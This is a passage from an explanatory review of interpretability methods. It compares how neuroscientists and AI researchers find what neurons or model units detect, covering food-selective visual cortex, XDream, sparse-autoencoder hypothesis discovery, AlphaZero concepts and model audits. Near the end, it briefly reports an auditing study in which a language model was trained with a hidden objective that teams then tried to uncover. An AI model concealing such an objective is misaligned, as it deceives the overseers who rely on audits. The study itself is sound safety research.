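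This is a good argument for keeping controlled stimuli, and the horse probes that relied on backgrounds show what can go wrong with photographs. But it addresses only false confirmation, not the problem of features that researchers never think to test. An experiment with bars can show that orientation matters to a neuron, but its results give researchers no reason to try a corner.

### Mistakes in a network with known answers

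Nobody knows for certain what a neuron in a brain detects, so it is hard to say how often experimenters get it wrong. Bae and colleagues therefore simulated experiments on a small artificial network, treating its units as neurons. They trained the network to sort 60,000 images into ten classes, including cars, trucks, cats and dogs. It had one output unit for each class, so they knew what each output unit was supposed to detect.

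Whether an image showed a truck explained 61% of the variation in the truck unit's activity. When the researchers left out the truck images, the best explanation was whether the image showed a car, which accounted for 30% of the variation and was highly significant. An experimenter without pictures of trucks would have reported a car neuron, just as Network Dissection labels a unit with the nearest concept in its dataset.

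In the next simulation, they added one veterinary hospital's logo to the cat pictures and another hospital's logo to the dog pictures. The network's accuracy on cats and dogs rose from 38% to 78%. When the researchers traced the two units' activity back to the pixels, it came mainly from the logos. An experimenter who overlooked the logos might conclude from the higher accuracy that the network had learned what cats and dogs look like.

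Bae and colleagues cite a real case like this one. Researchers often classify neurons in the sensory cortex as pain-related if they respond to a pinch with forceps but not to the stroke of a brush. The two stimuli also differ in texture. When Kim and colleagues separated texture from painfulness, most of the neurons that had seemed to encode pain were selective for texture.

In a third simulation, on decoding, the network labelled 28% of cat images correctly, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. A linear classifier trained on the network's last hidden layer just to tell cats from everything else recognised 82% of cat images, where guessing would give 50%. Bae and colleagues warn that the 82% figure makes the network's representation of cats look much better than it is. The figure also covers only cat images, so it doesn't show how often the classifier mistook other images for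 cats.

Finally, they considered *noise correlation*, the tendency of two neurons to vary together when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. Suppose she treats all pictures of dogs as the same stimulus, and two neurons respond more to small dogs. Their activity will rise and fall together from one picture to the next. She will attribute this to shared noise, although both neurons are responding to the dog's size, which she has ignored.

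The network was only about 53% accurate. The researchers also introduced the errors on purpose, so their simulations show that such errors can produce convincing results, but not how common the errors are in neuroscience.

### Evolving images for a neuron

Experimenters can rely less on their own choices by letting a neuron's firing guide the search for stimuli. Ponce and colleagues did this with macaques in 2019, using the method that became XDream. A generative network turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The experimenter starts with random codes, shows the animal the resulting images and records the neuron's response to each. An algorithm then produces new codes from those that gave the strongest responses, and the process repeats. The method requires no knowledge of the neuron's wiring and no guess about which images will make it fire most.

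Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on units in artificial networks, where they could compare the evolved images with more than 1.4 million photographs. One unit had learned to detect goldfish. Its highest activation was 30.7 for 10,000 randomly chosen photographs and 40.6 for the whole collection. After 500 rounds of 20 images each, XDream produced an image with an activation of 72.4. For most units in other layers and other networks, XDream's images also produced higher activations than the best photograph, though they did no better than random photographs in the early layers of two networks.

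They also found that, for units in late layers, photographs from only ten categories worked less well than the same number of photographs from the whole collection. Traditional experiments may have the same problem, since they often use only a few categories, such as faces, houses and tools.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, begin with an observation that such experiments can easily miss. When they showed macaques a broad range of photographs, most visual neurons responded strongly to images whose subjects had little in common. One neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Such a neuron responds either to several unrelated things, as many units in artificial networks do, or to some small feature that the images share but people don't notice.

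They evolved two sets of images for the same recording site, one with a generator that produces textures without recognisable objects and the other with a generator that produces realistic pictures of objects. The table shows how often evolution significantly increased the firing rate in V1, V4 (a middle stage of visual processing) and the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT, a later stage).

| Area | Texture generator | Object generator |
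|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In PIT, the two images evolved for a site often looked quite different overall but shared a local feature. At one site, the object generator produced a bird on grass and the texture generator produced a brown curved surface resembling the curve of the bird's neck. Wang and Ponce conclude that many PIT neurons respond to local features like this one rather than to whole objects.

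The evidence for this is statistically clear but modest. When Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted the responses, the maps for the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with about 0 for different sites. They accept that some sites may also respond to unrelated features at certain moments. Some of their recordings combine several neurons, which could make a site seem to respond to unrelated things even if each neuron doesn't.

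The V1 results show that this method has its own bias. An experimenter with only the object generator would have failed at all ten V1 sites, though the texture generator succeeded at every one. A generator offers far more images than a hand-picked set, but the search is still limited to images the generator can produce.

### Food in the visual cortex

The best example of an overlooked category comes from studies of people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity in *voxels*, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Researchers have used it to find areas of the visual cortex that respond selectively to faces, places, bodies and words. MIT News reports that they found most of these areas because they were looking for them. Nancy Kanwisher, who discovered the face areas, says this approach can limit what researchers find.

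Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, searched for selective responses without a list of categories. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which contains brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. An algorithm described each voxel's responses as a sum of a few components shared by many voxels. This can reveal a preference that a standard test misses. If most neurons in a voxel prefer faces and a minority prefer food, the voxel will look face-selective. But if other voxels mix the same two preferences in different proportions, the algorithm can separate them.

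Four of the components matched the known preferences for faces, places, bodies and words, which is a good check on the method. Another, which nobody had expected, responded strongly to pictures of food, and more than to other images with similar colours, shapes and textures.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, analysed the same dataset in a different way. They hand-labelled the 1,000 photographs that all eight people might have seen, recording what each one showed, where the scene was and how close it appeared. They looked for voxels that responded more to food than to everything else, and found two strips of them in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, one on each side of an area that responds to faces. They then checked the result with other photographs, and the ones that activated these strips most were overwhelmingly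 of food.

Jain and colleagues describe this approach as "hypothesis-free", but it is supervised by the definitions used here, since it could find food selectivity only because food was one of the labels. A third study, by Pennock and colleagues, also found food-selective areas, but all three analyses used data from the same eight people.

Jain and colleagues therefore scanned new participants, using grey pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds. They found a food-selective area next to the face area in every participant, so neither colour nor the surrounding scene could be the main cause of the response. The area's position varied between participants, so averaging across them blurred it.

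Researchers had studied responses to food for years, so the category was not entirely overlooked, but their results were inconsistent. In one review, only 41% of the 17 experiments contributed to the food-related clusters. Researchers missed the response partly because food was not on the usual list of categories and partly because the standard analysis obscured it even when they looked for it.

The dataset also influenced the discovery. Its photographs come from a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object, 13 of them food, so the scans contain plenty of responses to food. A search of this kind would probably miss a category that seldom appears in the photographs. The results also depend on which brain region is searched. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* concedes that its "hypothesis-neutral" models relied on brain areas chosen using prior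 knowledge.

### Food or something to grasp

Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) propose in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* that a brain area that responds to food does so partly because people pick food up and use it, as they do tools. If so, the area may not represent food as such. The researchers scanned 20 adults looking at 48 grey pictures of objects without backgrounds, eight from each of six groups: foods that people eat with their hands, three kinds of tool, other objects that people handle, and animals.

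The researchers located food-selective voxels by comparing responses to food with responses to animals, and tool-selective voxels by comparing responses to tools with responses to animals. They measured the overlap between the two sets of voxels by intersection over union, as Network Dissection does. The overlap averaged 43% in the lateral visual cortex, on the side of the brain, and 36% in the ventral visual cortex. Some earlier studies had defined food-selective areas as those that respond more to food than to tools, but that definition excludes any area that responds equally to both.

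Because animals were the comparison, an area that responds to any object more than to animals would appear both food-selective and tool-selective. The ventral area may be like this, because it also responded strongly to the other objects. The lateral area didn't respond strongly to them, so its overlap is better evidence of something that food and tools share. But people can grasp the other objects too, so graspability alone doesn't explain the result. The result better fits Ritchie and colleagues' fuller account, in which food and tools are both objects that people use in familiar, self-directed actions.

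The study can't show that graspability causes the response to food, because all its foods were easy to grasp. A study that included soup or rice would test this more directly, and Ritchie and colleagues say that foods eaten with utensils remain to be tested. They also don't regard food and tools as equivalent for the visual cortex.

The original discoverers have narrowed their claim. In the conference abstract *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) report testing the food component in six new people. It again responded more to food than to other things in natural scenes, even when the pictures were grey. The difference was smaller for pictures of tabletops and similar surfaces, and there was no difference when food and other objects appeared alone on a white background.

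This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' second experiment, in which isolated food worked well. But Jain and colleagues used isolated pictures to find their area, while Fang and colleagues used natural scenes. Bao and Gong's (2025) study of macaques, *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, suggests that both could be right. They found three food-selective areas in four animals and recorded from individual neurons in one of those areas. Some neurons there responded more to realistic photographs of food, and others to food cut out from its background. If human brains have a similar mixture, the neurons a study detects depend on its choice of pictures. Ritchie and colleagues used pictures without backgrounds, so they may not have measured the response that Khosla and colleagues discovered.

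Other recent work suggests that the two areas need separate explanations. Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, found one food-selective cluster that partly overlapped with areas for tools and other objects people handle, and another, closer to the middle of the brain, where visual properties such as clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour mattered more. Cortinovis's doctoral thesis, *Action-Related Organization of Object Representations in Human Visual Cortex and Topographic Models*, gives a fuller account and reports that the ventral cluster responded more to groups of objects than to single ones, while the lateral cluster did the opposite. The ventral cluster's preference may be relevant because food often comes in groups, such as a plate of peas.

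*Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* (Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues, September 2026) still describes the basis of food selectivity as debated. The researchers scanned 25 young women looking at 96 pictures of food and found that response patterns reflected how fattening and how healthy the women thought the foods were. They could not separate the two judgments. Because every picture showed food, the study also cannot determine whether the responses depend on food itself or on graspability.

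There is good evidence that parts of the visual cortex respond more to food than to other things in natural scenes, but it is less certain that "food" is the right name for what they respond to. For the lateral area, the evidence currently favours an explanation based on action, while colour and grouping seem more relevant to the ventral area.

### How far the comparison goes

Choosing inputs poses much the same problem in neuroscience as in artificial networks. Food and graspability are hard to separate in pictures of sandwiches for the same reason that colour and ownership were hard to separate in single Othello positions. Searches without labels also share a weakness in both fields. Lampinen and colleagues warn that methods that look for the largest sources of variation can miss weak but important signals.

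Studying artificial networks differs most from studying brains in what researchers can record. A researcher can record every unit of an artificial network, including those that are almost never active, so Olshausen's problem of biased sampling largely disappears. She can run the same input twice and get the same activations, apart from any randomness she adds. She can also change a single activation and see how the output changes, or train a second copy of the network on different data. Experimenters can do little of this with human volunteers.

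She can also try any input she likes. XDream's limit of 10,000 images reflects what is practical with an animal, whereas a network can process millions. She can calculate from the network's weights how each pixel should change to increase a unit's activation, which an experimenter working with neurons has to find by trial and error.

But even if she can try any input, she still has to choose which ones to try. Xiao and Kreiman had complete access to the goldfish unit and over 1.4 million photographs, and the best of these still produced little more than half the activation of the evolved image. The researcher with the film reviews can record every activation in her model for all 10,000 reviews, but if one of its units mainly detects computer code, she will see only its weak responses to reviews and may label it based on those.

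Findings about brains don't necessarily hold for artificial networks, either. In Wang and Ponce's experiments, the texture generator produced higher activations than the object generator in every tested layer of an artificial image classifier, including the layer that classifies the object. In the macaques, this advantage disappeared by PIT. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* also reports only a moderate match between the categories that the human visual cortex and artificial networks are most selective for. The selectivity was explained mainly by semantic properties in the brain and mostly by visual properties in the networks. A food-selective area in the brain is therefore a reason to check an image network for something similar, but it is weak evidence that the network has it.

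## Finding candidates without labels, then testing them with labels

Unsupervised discovery can produce a candidate concept that nobody listed, but the candidate may be an accident of the data or have the wrong name. Testing it with labelled data can catch both mistakes. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders suit the search for unknown concepts and that simple baselines do better on known ones, so it makes sense to use autoencoders first and baselines second. Research on the visual cortex followed roughly this order. A search without categories found a response to food, and later experiments tested whether "food" was the right name for it.

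### The workflow

Suppose the film-review researcher's model also predicts how many stars each reviewer gave. She wants to know what affects this prediction besides the reviewer's opinion of the film.

1. She trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for a large collection of reviews. It has 16,384 latents and needs no labels.
2. She selects latents that predict the model's rating among reviews whose authors gave the same number of stars.
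3. She names each selected latent by comparing passages that activate it strongly with passages that activate it weakly. One latent seems to respond to sarcasm.
4. She collects new reviews, and people who cannot see the latent's activity label them for sarcasm. The set includes near misses, such as sincere gushing, jokes without sarcasm and plain insults.
5. She trains a probe for sarcasm on part of the new set and scores it on the rest. She compares this score with the floor, from a classifier that counts words, and with the score of the same kind of probe on a randomised copy of the model.
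6. She changes the activations along the latent's direction and checks whether the predicted rating moves as expected, and by more than it does for random directions of the same length.
7. She reports how many candidates she selected, named and tested, and how many failed at each step.

Without the condition in step 2, the strongest latents would mostly be about praise and complaint, which she already knew. Conditions can also reveal effects that cancel out. For example, if sarcasm raises the predicted rating by half a star in reviews of comedies and lowers it by half a star in equally many reviews of dramas, its average effect is zero. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds conditions to an existing discovery method. This is straightforward because only the statistical model that selects the latents has to change.

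The near misses in step 4 lower the scores of names that are too broad, but only slightly if they make up a small part of the test set. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses a benchmark with 36 examples of each concept, 36 random passages without it and 2 to 8 near misses, such as code that manipulates data structures but never mentions the JSON format. Suppose a detector for "JSON" really responds to any code that manipulates data structures. It ranks every example above the random passages but does no better than chance at separating the examples from five near misses, so its AUC over the whole set is (36 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/41, or 0.94. On the near misses alone it is 0.5. Researchers should therefore score the near misses separately, as Balasubramanian and Feizi do.

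Step 7 is easy to skip. Confirming five out of five tested concepts would be impressive, but if 100 were tested at the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about five confirmations.

### Why discovery and testing need separate data

Suppose none of the 16,384 latents is related to the predicted rating. On average, about 819 of them would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. A language model could name most of these, and some of the names would sound plausible.

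One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003, and the chance of one or more false positives is then at most 5%. But a latent's effect has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero to pass, instead of 2.

The other remedy is a *held-out set*, data that played no part in the search. If the researcher tests all 819 latents again on new reviews at the 5% level, about 41 will pass by chance. She can do better by testing only the 20 strongest candidates on the new reviews and dividing the 5% threshold by 20, which gives 0.0025, or about 3 standard errors. The chance that any of 20 meaningless candidates passes is then at most 5%.

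This works only if the reviews are new. The 20 strongest of 16,384 meaningless latents will typically have *p*-values below about 20/16,384, or 0.0012. If she tested them on the reviews she used to choose them, all 20 would probably pass the threshold of 0.0025.

Holding out reviews leaves fewer for the search. To detect an effect 80% of the time, she needs about twice as many reviews at the threshold of 0.000003 as at 0.0025, so holding out half her reviews gains her little sensitivity over testing every latent on all of them. The better reason to hold out reviews is to test the name she gave the latent. The strict threshold tests whether the latent predicts the rating, but she intends to report that sarcasm does, and she chose the word "sarcasm" after reading passages from the data she searched. Only new reviews can test that name fairly. She should also split the data by film, because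 otherwise a latent that responds to one film's title could pass both the search and the held-out test.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) favours testing many candidates at once with statistical methods designed for large numbers of variables. Its autoencoder was trained on an outside collection of text, so the test data did not affect which latents it learned.

### Headlines, speeches and restaurant reviews

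Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The method looks for properties of a text that predict an outcome, and it covers the steps from extraction to testing names on held-out text. They applied it to the speaker's party in speeches to the US Congress, the star rating in restaurant reviews, and which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks. The headlines came from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown readers one of the two.

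An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a TopK autoencoder re-encodes those numbers as roughly a thousand latents. A regression that penalises the total size of its weights then keeps 20 latents. GPT-4o compares ten texts that activate a latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly and suggests what distinguishes them. The method generates three suggestions for each latent and keeps the one that best sorts another 200 texts. Because the weak examples also activate the latent, they are more like near misses than random texts would be.

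For the test, GPT-4o-mini marked which of the 20 descriptions applied to each held-out text, and a regression used all 20 together to predict the outcome. At a significance threshold of 0.0025, 15 of the 20 descriptions passed in each dataset, for a total of 45 out of 60. An average of 0.15 would pass by chance. Three competing methods had 20 to 24 passes. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock beat their rivals on clicks 16 percentage points more often than other headlines did, while headlines that asked the reader a question did so 12 points less often.

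These effects are real but small. No single description of the headlines had an AUC above 0.58, and all 20 together reached 0.69. Some of the 15 descriptions that failed are still related to the outcome. A joint regression splits the effect between overlapping descriptions, so one can fail because another already captures the same information.

Movva and colleagues also compared their findings with those of simpler methods. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. HypotheSAEs proposed 100 descriptions, of which 33 passed, and adding those raised the AUC to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 still helped to predict the party when the regression included the phrases. The descriptions were also easier to interpret. For example, the phrase "oil companies" was typical of Democrats, but only the corresponding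 description shows that they were criticising the companies.

The whole analysis of Congress took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, because a language model had to label texts only for the few latents the regression had already selected. Slides from an NBER conference recommend that economists follow a similar sequence, using machine learning to discover what to measure and conventional methods to analyse it.

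Movva and colleagues studied headlines and speeches, not the embedding model, so they did not need an untrained baseline or an intervention on activations. A researcher studying a network would replace the clicks with the network's output and continue with steps 5 and 6. Readers saw randomly assigned headlines, so the choice of headline caused the difference in clicks, but mentioning surprise may not explain it, because two headlines usually differ in other ways too.

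### AlphaZero's concepts and four grandmasters

The earlier paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to show that the network encodes many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find concepts that chess players did not have, so having to name concepts in advance would have been an obstacle. They instead used the program's own choices to provide the contrast that usually comes from labels.

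Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, the program's search produces the line of play it prefers and several worse ones. An algorithm then looks for a vector of weights, most of them zero, that gives a higher weighted sum of activations along the preferred line than along the worse ones. They used labelled concepts to check that this method finds good vectors.

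Most of the candidate vectors were useless because they described ideas that were already known or that applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues tried teaching each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained the weaker version on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. Training on a concept's own positions worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

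Schut and colleagues next filtered the remaining vectors for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each one from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from directions typical of grandmasters' games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions consistently did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the first filter and 17 passed both.

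Each grandmaster then tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant, but call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The count of concepts is weaker evidence than the average, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time if the lessons had no effect.

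The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players. The experiment with student networks controlled for it by including lessons with random positions, and the same control with people would have helped settle the question.

This study shows how to test a concept without naming it, since the grandmasters never saw a label. Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. In one example, AlphaZero provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king's position and later gives up its queen for long-term advantage. Players know both ideas separately, but the grandmaster who saw the position missed the combination. The concept could therefore be one that has no name or an unusual mixture of named ones.

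Extracted concepts can also do badly on a test, as a later study showed. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, trained autoencoders on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. The design separates latents that should differ between good and bad lines of play from latents that the lines share. A probe then used the latents to classify lines as good or bad. Its *F*₁ score, which combines the share of good lines it finds with how often it is right when it labels a line good, was only 0.57 with the latents meant to differ and 0.54 with the shared ones. Some latents seemed to represent familiar ideas such as threats by a rook, but the scores are weak evidence that the method isolated the program's plans.

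### Guess, remove and search again

Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, HARP, needs no autoencoder. It gives a language model agent access to a database of 26 million activations from Gemma-2-9B, each stored with the text around it. The agent receives an activation from a new passage without seeing the passage and has to work out which concepts it contains.

The agent starts by retrieving the stored activations most similar to the new one. If their texts are mostly about music, it guesses "music" and averages some of these activations to get a direction. It then removes this direction from the new activation, using the same formula as amnesic probing. The agent searches the database again with what is left of the activation and might find texts about record charts. It accepts "music" only if that theme has disappeared from the new results.

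Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on summaries of laws and short Wikipedia passages, with a language model as judge. They report that its five guesses covered 1.9 times as much of the content as those from an autoencoder, and 1.6 times as much as those from an *activation oracle*, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. They conclude that methods that need training do not yet extract much beyond what a search of their training data could recover.

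HARP's acceptance rule can let through a wrong concept name. Suppose the retrieved texts are all lists of songs, and the new passage is a list of chemicals. The agent guesses "music", but the average of the retrieved activations also contains whatever represents lists. Removing this average makes all the song lists less similar to the remainder, so music disappears from the results and the agent accepts "music" as the concept. To guard against this, the agent can write texts that resemble the retrieved ones but lack the suspected concept, such as lists of rivers, and include their activations as negative examples.

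The scores also measure how well HARP recovers a passage's content, which anyone could get by reading the passage. Running HARP on a randomised copy of Gemma would show how much of HARP's success depends on what Gemma learned.

### Audits of finished models

Comparing several models can reveal habits that an auditor would not think to test for. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) generated hypotheses about how answers differ among some widely used models, then measured the differences. It found that Grok-4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was more likely than a Qwen model to present information in a table, by 38.1 points.

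Another hypothesis about GPT-OSS-120B was that its answers contain corrupted characters, with a difference of 35.4 points. Few auditors would have listed this in advance. The corruption may come from the model, or equally from the software that collected or stored the answers, so an auditor should run the model again with different software before reporting it. These comparisons only cover what the models write, and an auditor would need access to the models' activations to find out why they write it.

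Nobody knows what a perfect audit of a commercial model would find. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by training a language model to have a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed. This is encouraging for auditors with full access, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams also had other tools.

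### Missing candidates and partial names

Testing cannot recover a concept that the search never proposed. HARP at first missed what the laws in its test were about because its database contained few legal texts. Adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem. Balasubramanian and Feizi could notice the gap because they had reference concepts written by people to compare with the results. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar model without such references would have seen a list of reasonable guesses, with no sign that anything was missing.

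She can estimate how much her search misses by withholding some concepts she already knows and checking whether the search finds them. Movva and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles. They created an outcome that was positive for articles on any of five topics, and HypotheSAEs found two of the topics exactly. Its descriptions of the other three were slightly too narrow or too broad, such as roads in New York State instead of roads in the whole Northeast. The average *F*₁ score between the descriptions and the true topics was 0.58, and fell to 0.47 with 15 topics. These were the most common topics in the collection, so rarer ones would probably have been harder to find.

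Running two different searches gives another estimate of the total number of concepts. Suppose one finds 40 concepts that pass all the tests and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first search's concepts, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all concepts, and the total is about 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about ten undiscovered. But two searches that both favour common concepts are not independent, so the true total is probably higher.

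A name that covers only part of what a latent responds to causes a different problem. Suppose the sarcasm latent responds to both sarcastic and sincere exaggeration. The labelled test may correctly show that the model represents sarcasm, and changing the latent may change the predicted rating. But if that change comes mainly from sincere exaggeration, the two results are about different concepts, even though both are sound.

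Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far a latent and its name can diverge. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts that activate the latent and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1, and let *S*′ be the same difference for texts that do and don't fit the name. Then

|*S* − *S*′| ≤ (1 − *m*)/*q*.

Here *m* is either the share of texts activating the latent that also fit the name or the share of texts fitting the name that also activate the latent, whichever is smaller. *q* is either the share of all texts that don't activate the latent or the share that don't fit the name, whichever is smaller.

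Suppose the latent and the name each apply to 5% of texts, *S* is 0.16 and *m* is 80%. The limit is then 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. This is larger than the effect, so the name might predict nothing even though it fits the latent fairly well. The formula alone can rule this out only if *m* is at least 85%. For effects as small as those in the headlines, testing the name directly is more useful than relying on its similarity to the latent.

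Naming the candidates can also reintroduce a list of concepts, because researchers choose the vocabulary. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an autoencoder on CLIP's activations for images and gave each latent the closest of 20,000 common English words. It then used the named latents as the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Finding latents before naming them avoids requiring the network to detect concepts it never learned, but, as with CLIP-Dissect, every latent gets a word whether or not one fits. In a study with human participants, the images that activated a latent had less in common when the latent's direction was further from its assigned word. Some of these latents may have no clear meaning, while others may just need a better word, and Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to help.

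The researcher with the film reviews should therefore report both what share of the latent's activity occurs in sarcastic reviews and what share of sarcastic reviews activate it. If 90% of sarcastic reviews activate the latent but only 30% of its activity occurs in them, she has good reason to read the other reviews that activate it before calling it a sarcasm latent.
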